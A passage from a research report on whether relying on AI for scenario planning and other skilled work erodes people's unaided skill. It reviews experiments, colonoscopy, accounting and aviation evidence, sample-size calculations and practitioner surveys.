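Planners have long argued that the process of creating scenarios is valuable, and Harford extends this argument to forecasts. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. If forecasting makes people more open-minded, Brier scores don't measure that benefit, and an organization that buys its forecasts from Cassi AI would not receive it.

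The experiments with people and models all measured work that people did with the model at hand or had just finished with its help, so none tested how well those people would do afterwards without it. Cristofaro and colleagues could have given their 252 professionals a second product without ChatGPT. Parra-Moyano and colleagues could have asked the executives for an unaided forecast of another stock. The consultant study came closest, since every consultant began with a similar case without AI, which gave the researchers an unassisted score. But the researchers did not give the consultants another unaided case at the end, so nobody knows whether those who had relied on GPT-4 would have done as well on it as on the first.

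## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

Outside foresight, researchers have tested how well schoolchildren, programmers, customer-service agents and lawyers work alone after practicing with AI. Some people who had used AI did worse than those who had not, and others did better, in one case three months into the trial.

### Practice with AI, then a test without it

In the full version of such a trial, researchers test everyone without AI, randomly assign them to practice with or without it, and then test everyone again without it. The effect of AI on learning is the AI group's improvement minus the other group's improvement.

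Suppose planners who practice by hand improve from 50 to 65 on an unaided planning test, while planners who practice with a model improve from 50 to 58. The second group gained 7 points less but still plans better than before. Many trials report only the final scores, and in those trials a lower score for the AI group usually means that people learned less, not that they lost a skill.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly involve students and novices, whose skill is still forming, while data on everyday AI use come mostly from people who are already skilled. So most of these trials are better evidence about the utility's recruit, who never learned to write a scenario, than about its director, who used to know how.

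The trials also need to be long. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a British classroom trial of an AI tutor, recommends giving each student one kind of support for a whole study, ideally over several months, which few trials have done.

### Better practice, worse exams

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial, with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practiced without AI, some with a GPT-4 chatbot that would supply answers, and some with a tutor built on the same model that gave teacher-written hints and withheld solutions. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that practice scores rose 48 percent with the chatbot and 127 percent with the tutor. All the students then took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group that practiced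 without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but students' much higher practice scores with it did not lead to more learning. The chatbot's harm was smaller than "17 percent" may suggest. It was about 5 points on a 100-point exam, or 0.19 standard deviations (SD), a unit that compares a difference with the usual spread of scores.

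Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a larger gap among 52 software engineers. All could search the web and read instructions while doing a basic coding task, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

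*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports the difference as 0.74 SD (p = 0.010) and says the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Because the experiment had only 52 participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. But Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Sometimes people who practice with AI neither gain nor lose skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a trial of 573 people, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some consultants ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data-science tasks outside their skills. Those consultants did better work than the ones without ChatGPT, but the researchers found no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions on their own afterwards. The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes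 people stronger only while they wear it. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor for mathematical proofs improved students' homework but had no significant effect on their exams.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each, about half the participants practiced with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the problems and solutions, so participants could get the right answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

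| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the gap between the groups. The researchers dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could stay in by copying answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they selected people by a short test before practice. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance.

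Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without AI feels harder. If so, that could matter more for foresight than any loss of skill at fractions. Wack's planners at Shell got their best ideas by working through scenarios that had failed, and a planner who expects an answer in seconds may stop before that point. But the participants had used AI for only about 15 minutes, took the test immediately afterward, and lost no money by skipping questions, while a planner who has to answer to a board has more reason to keep going.

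*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) was a smaller experiment in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could request AI help at a randomly set price. People asked for more help when it was cheap. Scores later rose by 1.32 points among those offered cheap help, 1.66 among those offered expensive help and 1.95 among those offered none. This order is what one would expect if help replaced practice, but the evidence is weak, because even the difference between cheap help and no help only just passes a lenient significance test (one-sided p < 0.10). All three groups improved, including the one that used the most help.

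### When AI users did better afterwards

The best-known contrary result comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who studied 5,172 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Tsipursky reports that agents kept some of this gain when the assistant was unavailable, and that less experienced agents had begun to communicate like stronger ones. They had in effect been reading good examples and seeing how customers reacted. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the researchers relied on outages at a single firm.

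In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test without AI right afterwards, these students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 61st percentile. A week later they still scored 0.21 SD higher, and graders rated an essay they wrote without AI 0.24 SD higher, though neither of these later results quite meets the usual standard for statistical significance.

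Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the immediate test, and the researchers estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of their lead on it. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials and found an average gain of 0.19 SD on unaided tests, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Bastani's chatbot result is therefore unusual among trials with students. But the pool mixes open chatbots with guided tutors. It also excludes trials with professionals or general online participants, which leaves out Anthropic's engineers, the consultants and the people who solved fractions. None of these groups performed better unaided after using AI.

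A trial at the University of Minnesota used tasks closer to planning work. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 law students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo explaining an unfamiliar legal rule. About half used Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then answered six questions without AI or the sources, and spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who had used AI for the first memo also did better on the client's problem. The researchers had predicted that using AI would reduce comprehension.

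Daniel Schwarcz, one of the trial's researchers, says in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". In a comment on Leiter Reports (2026), one of the researchers attributes the result to students' better understanding of the sources. That may be right, but the students had their own first memos with them while they worked on the client's problem, and the AI users' memos were better, which could also explain the result. The six questions were a better test of understanding, and the researchers report only that AI did no harm on those.

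Cruces and colleagues (2026) gave adults a general business problem to solve with or without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others once the researchers took it away, and people with less education kept part of the gain they had made with it. Heavy users did well with the assistant even when they made little effort, but they did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard themselves.

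### Answers, explanations and time

How people use AI seems to explain part of the disagreement. When Liu and colleagues asked participants in the repeated fractions experiment how they had used the assistant, 61 percent said mainly for answers. That group later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 percent for those who never had an assistant.

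Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so these groups may have differed in other ways. People who reported not using it at all solved 89 percent, although they practiced in much the same way as the people who never had it. They must have been more able or more determined in a way that the short test before practice did not detect, and the answer-seekers may have been less able or less determined.

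Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern in their students' chat logs. A week later, students who had used AI to explain things were still ahead of the students without AI on the test, while those who had it write for them were not. But the result for the second group is based on only about six students, the 9 percent of roughly 70 users who had AI do the work without also asking for explanations.

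Better evidence comes from experiments that steer people at random toward one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes identified six:

| How researchers steered people toward learning | Difference on a later unaided test |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI to withhold answers (Bastani's tutor) | +0.18 SD |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to 0.14 SD |
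| Written guidance for users | +0.22 SD |
| Written guidance for users, in another trial | No gain |
| A programming tutor compared with ordinary ChatGPT | No clear difference |

In four of the six experiments, steering people to do more of the work themselves helped. In the trial where written guidance failed, students pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT but did no better on the exam. A company policy that tells planners to "use AI thoughtfully" might have the same result.

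Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a trial, people may use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) analyzed 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. High-school students' time fell by 31.3 percent, and fifth-graders' time did not detectably change. The study was not randomized, but it suggests that a trial with fixed time can miss the main way AI reduces practice.

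The utility's planners would resemble the Middlebury College students in Contractor and Reyes's trial only if they used the weeks a model saves them to do other planning work.

### Beginners, experts and later tests

Research on beginners and experts is harder to reconcile. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and followed the whole group for three months. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that independent lawyers who did not know who had used AI scored the AI users' drafts 0.34 SD higher after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90.

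On day 90, everyone also corrected sample drafts without AI. The AI group was still 0.32 SD ahead overall, according to the newsletter The Signal. Senior lawyers were 0.45 SD ahead. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience had gained the most while using the tool, but they had no average gain without it, and their scores became more spread out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* that Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

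The evidence about junior lawyers is thin. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), says that only 24 juniors did the unaided task, including 7 who had worked without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 SD, so juniors may have benefited as much as seniors did. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part of the trial, and Google supplied the tool and funded the trial.

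In customer service, the less experienced people gained most and kept part of the gain. Feedback may explain the difference between support agents and lawyers. A new support agent finds out within minutes whether a reply worked, while a junior lawyer may wait years to learn whether a patent holds up. Senior lawyers can use their experience to judge the AI's draft. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, delegation is riskier for new planners than for experienced ones, because planners, like lawyers, get slow feedback.

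The timing of the test also affects the result. Anthropic's engineers and the participants in the fractions experiments were tested right after using AI, so nobody knows whether they would still have been behind a month later. In a ten-session programming course for 10- to 17-year-olds by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), AI raised performance during practice by 1.67 SD but made no detectable difference on a test right afterwards. On a test a week later, AI users were 0.41 SD ahead, though that lead was only marginally significant. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found a lasting loss among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

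### Drafting first

The few experiments that vary the order of human and AI work give weaker support than one might expect to the common advice that planners should draft their own scenarios before asking a model.

Fischer and colleagues (2025), whose trial Contractor and Reyes summarize, gave 334 university students in Berlin two textbook excerpts on economics. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than students with only the textbook. Students who got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading alone first did not appear to help, but these students also had less time with the tutor, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of less tutoring. They also had not written anything during those ten minutes that they could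 compare with the tutor's explanation.

The Minnesota trial also tested AI on finished human work. At the end, all the law students had 20 minutes to use Gemini to revise their memos on the client's problem. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Part of this pattern could appear even if the AI had no effect, because memos with very high scores probably had some luck in the grading and would tend to score lower the next time. Still, the result gives planners a reason not to let a model rewrite a good draft in a hurry.

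Another approach is to add a scaffold that makes people think while they use AI. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people who wrote an essay with one scored 0.089 points higher than the comparison group on a scale from 1 to 4. They still scored 0.070 points higher on a later essay, which both groups wrote without the scaffold. Both differences are small, and a language model graded the essays. Removing the scaffold also doesn't show how people would perform without the AI.

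No trial has yet shown that drafting a plan before consulting a model protects people's ability to plan without AI. Drafting first is still sensible because it keeps planners' ideas independent of the model's, and memory research suggests that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

### How far the results carry to foresight

Most of these tasks had known answers. Participants in the fractions experiments saw the correct solution after every mistake, whether or not they had AI. A planner who writes a poor scenario may never find out that it was poor. Practicing without AI may therefore teach planners less than it teaches mathematics students, in which case planners would lose less by delegating the work. But planners can't learn from a model the way support agents did, by trying its suggestions and watching customers react.

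The trials also tested individuals, but a planning team learns partly as a group, which individual scores would not measure. If one planner works out why *Squeeze* could happen and explains it to the other nine, the utility may need only one author. But ten people who each question a model privately may all do well on a test and still have no shared understanding of the river's future.

The results are most useful for comparing degrees of delegation. A team that has the model summarize material but does the analysis itself delegates least, and resembles the Minnesota and Middlebury students, who did at least as well afterwards. The resemblance is partial, because the researchers gave the law students their five sources, while a scanner has to decide what deserves attention. Planners who approve finished scenarios delegate most, and are more like the people who asked for answers. I expect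 a recruit who approves scenarios to learn less than one who writes them, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how much less.

### An experiment for the water utility

A matching experiment would start with an unaided test on a planning case from another region. Researchers would then assign teams at random to four kinds of work and give the three that do foresight the same number of hours:

| Group | Work in each exercise |
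|---|---|
| Writers | Write scenarios and test strategies without AI |
| Drafters | Write scenarios, then ask a model for objections and revise |
| Readers | Receive a model's scenarios and use the time saved to test more strategies |
| Comparison group | Do no foresight work |

Everyone would complete three exercises over six months, then take a test without AI within a week and another a year later. The tests would use an unfamiliar problem, such as planning a power network, so that people could not succeed by remembering their water scenarios. Each planner would do one part of each test alone and another with the team. The sample would include recruits and veterans.

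Scenarios for 2045 are difficult to score because researchers can't wait to see what happens. They could give the teams disguised records from real utilities, ending decades ago, and ask for scenarios and a strategy. Raters who did not know which group a team belonged to would check whether the scenarios included the developments that later mattered, and whether the strategy could have coped with them. Researchers would need many cases because a team could do well on a single one by luck, as may have happened with Nvidia's share price in the experiment with executives. Raters could also score the reasoning in each scenario, so that a team would get credit for a well-reasoned scenario that did not happen.

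If writers did no better than the comparison group, the learning claim would be weakened, because writing scenarios would have taught them nothing that the test could detect. If writers did better than the comparison group but readers did as well as writers, the displacement claim would fail for this kind of work. If readers did worse than writers but drafters did as well as writers, planners would finally have good evidence for drafting first.

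The utility cannot run this experiment with its own ten planners. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

people. With five people in each of two groups, *d* would have to be about 1.8, more than twice the gap among Anthropic's engineers. Detecting a difference of 0.4 takes 98 people per group. Members of a team influence one another, which raises the number by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of the team and *r* is the correlation between its members' scores. For teams of five and an *r* of 0.2, each group needs about 36 teams, so the whole experiment needs 144 teams, or 720 people.

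Nobody appears to have run this experiment, even on a smaller scale. The experiments on foresight with ChatGPT did not include an unaided test afterwards, and the patent trial included one but did not measure foresight. The patent trial's registered design (Autor 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) could still serve as a model, because it combines junior and expert participants, two rounds three months apart, and raters who do not know who used AI. The researchers planned for up to 350 lawyers, enrolled 133 and kept 91 to the end. At the same dropout rate, a foresight trial would need to recruit about 1,050 planners to finish with 720.

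## Skill loss observed in hospitals, cockpits and accounting offices

Most of the trials tested people who were still learning. Evidence about experienced people losing a skill comes mainly from doctors, accountants and pilots who have relied on automation at work. None of them did strategic foresight, but their cases show how hard it is to notice the loss of a skill.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

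During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this rate at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

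The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. Before they had the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

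In the later period, the date determined whether a colonoscopy used AI, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, and no center went without AI to serve as a comparison. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening program on January 1, 2022. The centers used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture, since the reason for the colonoscopy is missing for 37 percent of all patients. Doctors with nearly twice as much work may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on inspection times, which might have revealed this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

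The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, down from 28.4 percent without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so the assisted rate should have been well above 28.4 percent if only the doctors' unaided skill had changed. Fewer adenomas among the patients or more rushed doctors would explain why detection was low both with and without AI after its introduction. The data also fit the explanation the researchers prefer, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

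The decline also varied greatly between centers. Detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the center with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent at the one with the lowest. Perhaps the better doctors had more skill to lose. The difference could also be chance, because a center that happens to have three unusually good months will usually do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

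### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers analyzed 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Three of them got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

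The Norwegian study is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish one, and it found no deskilling. But a true loss of between 2 and 5 points would be compatible with both studies, because the Norwegian confidence interval includes losses of up to about 5 points among experienced doctors, and the Polish one includes losses as small as 1.6.

The studies also tested doctors in different circumstances. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have paid less attention without it because they had grown used to its help. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect could disappear once the AI is gone for good. In that case, the Polish doctors were making less effort but had kept their skill. In Norway, the AI made no detectable difference to experienced doctors even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked using it. Any who ignored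 it would have had little chance to become dependent on it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one center in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who started with low rates stayed the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

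A detection rate can also miss what matters most, because it counts a tiny growth the same as a dangerous one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It attributes this to the AI drawing attention to trivial growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

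### Accountants without their software

The Polish researchers could look for a decline because the centers kept records of every procedure. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that kept no record of its accountants' skills and discovered by accident that those skills had declined.

The northern European company did accounting for other businesses. Part of its work was tracking how clients' buildings, machines and other fixed assets lost value. This was difficult because the country's tax and accounting rules treat the loss differently, and the differences accumulate over the years. In 2008 the company adopted specialized software, with no language model, that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports.

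The software was so reliable that the accountants largely stopped checking it, although they were legally responsible for the reports. They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. One accountant recalled tuning out during training sessions because the software would handle any change in the law. Managers made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and never assessed the others.

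In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the company's computing. The accountants asked for certain features, but they could not ask for functions they didn't know the old software had performed. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same company, reports that the managers left out the function that allocated depreciation differences because they regarded it as a "luxury feature". Nobody did this work by hand for two years. Clients and the tax agency eventually asked why the balance sheets did not match. The employee who knew the rules had left by then, so the company had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier.

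The accountants then rebuilt their knowledge. They used spreadsheets to work backwards from the old software's reports, studied the tax rules and attended newly compulsory training. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The loss was at least partly reversible, but the recovery depended on outsiders who noticed the errors and other people who still knew how to correct them.

The evidence consists mostly of 25 interviews, and nobody tested the accountants' skill before, during or after the seven years with the software (the earlier paper says more than a decade). The researchers found only three employees who had worked with both systems. One of them had never done the task by hand so, like the utility's recruit, she had never learned the skill in the first place. Errors in the reports had also been frequent before the software arrived. The case is strong evidence that the accountants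 could not do the work in 2015, but weaker evidence of how well they had done it in 2007.

### Airline pilots and the picture in their heads

Flying by hand requires several skills, which may not fade at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with less and less automation. With the autopilot off, pilots steered by hand but could still follow the computer's directions. When those directions were also removed, they had to use their instruments to work out where to steer. In the hardest condition, they also had to keep track of where the aircraft was and where it should go next.

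*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with thinking skills, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep these skills only if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies.

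Foresight judgment is much more like the thinking skills than like steering. The utility's planners also have to anticipate how the river and the utility's customers will change, and revise their expectations when something unexpected happens. A planner who edits the wording of a model's scenarios practices writing, but not deciding what the scenarios should be about.

However, the researchers had no scores for the same pilots from before they relied on automation. The pilots may have lost some of their ability to track the flight, or it may always have been weaker than their steering. Guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites the experiment as showing that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced", but the experiment cannot show how quickly skills erode because it tested pilots at only one point in their careers.

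Regulators have nevertheless encouraged pilots to practice manual flying. EASA (2013), the European regulator, asked airlines to include it in simulator training and, where feasible, in ordinary flights. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes a similar FAA alert from 2017, which leaves the decision about when to fly by hand to the captain. The alert advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night, and against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them.

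These are recommendations, and it is unclear how many airlines adopted them as rules. The FAA later designed a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask operators what they had done about the 2017 alert. According to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, manual flying still averaged less than five minutes per flight at three large airlines. Those minutes may also train the wrong skill, because a pilot who steers by hand with the map display on is practicing the skill that declined least in the simulator.

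ICAO also credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents. Pilots may therefore have become worse at some tasks while flying became safer, so evidence of skill loss is not necessarily evidence of harm. Medicine has no tested practice rule to copy either. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

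### Practice, feedback and a baseline

Three conditions affect whether a skill lasts and whether anyone can detect its decline: how often people use it, how soon they learn of their mistakes, and whether there is a record of their earlier performance.

| Skill | Frequency of practice | Delay before a mistake shows | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adenomas | Three or four colonoscopies a week per doctor in the Polish study | Possibly years, if a missed growth becomes cancer | Detection rate |
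| Steering an aircraft | Minutes per flight | Seconds | Simulator checks |
| Tracking the flight without a map | Rare | Usually minutes | Simulator checks, if they include it |
| Fixed-asset accounting | Regular until 2008, then mostly left to the software | Months or years | None |
| Foresight judgment | One round every five to seven years at Denver Water | Often decades | Usually none |

Foresight is in the worst position on all three, and accounting comes closest to it. Colonoscopy resembles foresight in one respect, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't know it. A decline in skill becomes visible only when someone adds up the results of hundreds of procedures. A planner who overlooks an early sign of change is equally unaware of it, but there is no detection rate for planners that would reveal a decline.

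MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must also stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. They can practice these tasks against a known standard. Planners could practice too, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a good answer.

### Why a planning team would not notice

Suppose a planning team scored each exercise as a hit if its scenarios included the development that later mattered most, and as a miss otherwise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent level, it would need about

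*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

exercises before the change and as many after it. For the Polish decline, *p*₁ is 0.284 and *p*₂ is 0.224, so *n* is 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820. The Polish study was slightly smaller than that and had roughly a 75 percent chance of detecting a decline of this size. The Norwegian study, with more than 1,000 procedures by experienced doctors in each phase, had almost a 90 percent chance.

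A busy planning department might run four exercises a year:

| Fall in the hit rate | Exercises needed in each period | Years in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 22.4% | about 820 | 205 |
| 28.4% to 14.2% | 127 | 32 |
| 80% to 40% | 20 | 5 |

Even if its hit rate fell by half from a high level, the team would need five years of records from before it adopted the model and five from after to detect the drop, and would then have to wait for events to settle each score. The water utility, which runs a round every six years, would need 120 years of records for each period. Forty utilities could pool their results, and graded scores would carry more information than hits and misses, but both approaches require organizations to agree on a scoring method and start using it before they delegate the work.

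The calculation also assumes that the team keeps working without the model. Doctors in Poland did so because the system shut off automatically on certain days. The accountants had to once their software was gone, and Casner and colleagues deliberately turned off the pilots' automation. A utility that uses a model in every round would have no unaided results to compare.

A plan also has no equivalent of a tax agency to check it. The accountants' errors came to light because outsiders compared figures that were supposed to match. If a plan for 2045 leaves out the possibility that farmers sell their water rights, its figures can still add up. By the time the omission matters, most of the ten planners will have moved on or retired. Their successors could blame an unusual drought, bad luck or the model used in 2026, but they couldn't tell whether a team with more practice would have anticipated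 the sales.

### A skill that may never have been strong

All of this assumes that planners had a skill to lose. People usually become good at a task by doing it often and quickly finding out what they got wrong, and foresight offers little chance to do either. At Denver Water's pace, a planner takes part in about five rounds in a 30-year career, while a doctor in the Polish study performed that many colonoscopies in under two weeks. The planner may also retire before learning how most of the plans turned out. According to NASA slides based on the pilot experiment, hand-eye skills such as steering last if people once learned them well, but planners may never have learned foresight that well.

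Some of the workplace evidence fits the view that some people have little skill to lose. The detection rate hardly fell at the Polish center where it was lowest, and the Japanese doctors who started with low rates did not get worse. The managers' pooled ranking of Kickstarter projects was only a little better than chance. If planners' unaided foresight is about that good, a utility that delegates its scenarios to a language model loses very little skill and may get better scenarios.

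Nobody would observe a decline in foresight if it were invisible or if it never happened, so the absence of reported cases does not favor either view.

There is reason to think planners have at least some skill to lose. Shell's team wrote several sets of scenarios within about three years and, by Wack's account, improved considerably, so a team can learn when the rounds come close together and managers react to each one. Foresight judgment also draws on ordinary work. An engineer who reads river gauges every week and hears why customers complain gets frequent practice and fairly quick feedback, and may notice a change that no scenario exercise would have taught her to look for. Delegating one planning round every six years would not harm that knowledge, but also having a model review the gauges and complaints in her place might.

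An organization could test, without involving AI, whether its planners have any foresight skill to lose. It would give the same cases from old records to veterans of several planning rounds and to equally experienced colleagues who had never taken part, and everyone would work unaided. As with the experiment proposed for the water utility, several organizations would have to take part to provide enough people. If the veterans did no better, foresight exercises had probably taught them little that such cases can measure. If they did better, the exercises might be the reason, or managers might have picked their best people to take part. Either result would give the organizations a baseline for unaided performance, which the accounting firm never had.

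## Surveys and reports from foresight practitioners

How much judgment planners could lose depends partly on how much of their work they delegate. The best adoption figures come from a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, which the OECD and the World Economic Forum ran in mid-2025 and published that November. Two-thirds of the experts used AI. Of those, 69 percent used it to analyze or group trends, 63 percent to develop scenarios and 60 percent to scan for early signs of change.

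The 63 percent figure doesn't show how many experts let a model write their scenarios. A planner who asks a model to find weaknesses in her draft would give the same answer as one who asks for four finished scenarios. The organizers' three levels of use are more informative. Most experts were at the lowest level and very few at the highest, though the white paper gives no percentage for the latter. Custom tools were more common, with 12 percent of respondents relying on them and 32 percent using a hybrid approach, but using such tools doesn't imply full delegation.

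The respondents came from the networks of the organizers and the Dubai Future Foundation, so they were specialists who keep in touch with colleagues abroad. The water utility's engineers and finance staff, who do foresight once every six years, would probably not belong to such a network. Only about 111 respondents used AI, so even with a random sample, the 63 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

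### A warning about deskilling without a measurement

The white paper's conclusion warns of "deskilling" or over-reliance on AI, but none of its published questions asks whether anyone's foresight skill has declined. These come closest:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you have the skills to use AI in foresight work? | Yes: 93% in the private sector, 53% in the public sector |
| Will AI pose risks to effective foresight in the next five years? | Very high risk: 6%. Moderately high: 19%. Depends on context: 65% |
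| Will AI change the role of foresight practitioners in the next five years? | Among AI users, reduce it: 18%. Significantly support or enhance it: 32% |

A planner can become very good at using AI while forgetting how to write a scenario herself. Her role can also grow while her skill declines, for example if her employer asks for more scenarios because they cost less to produce.

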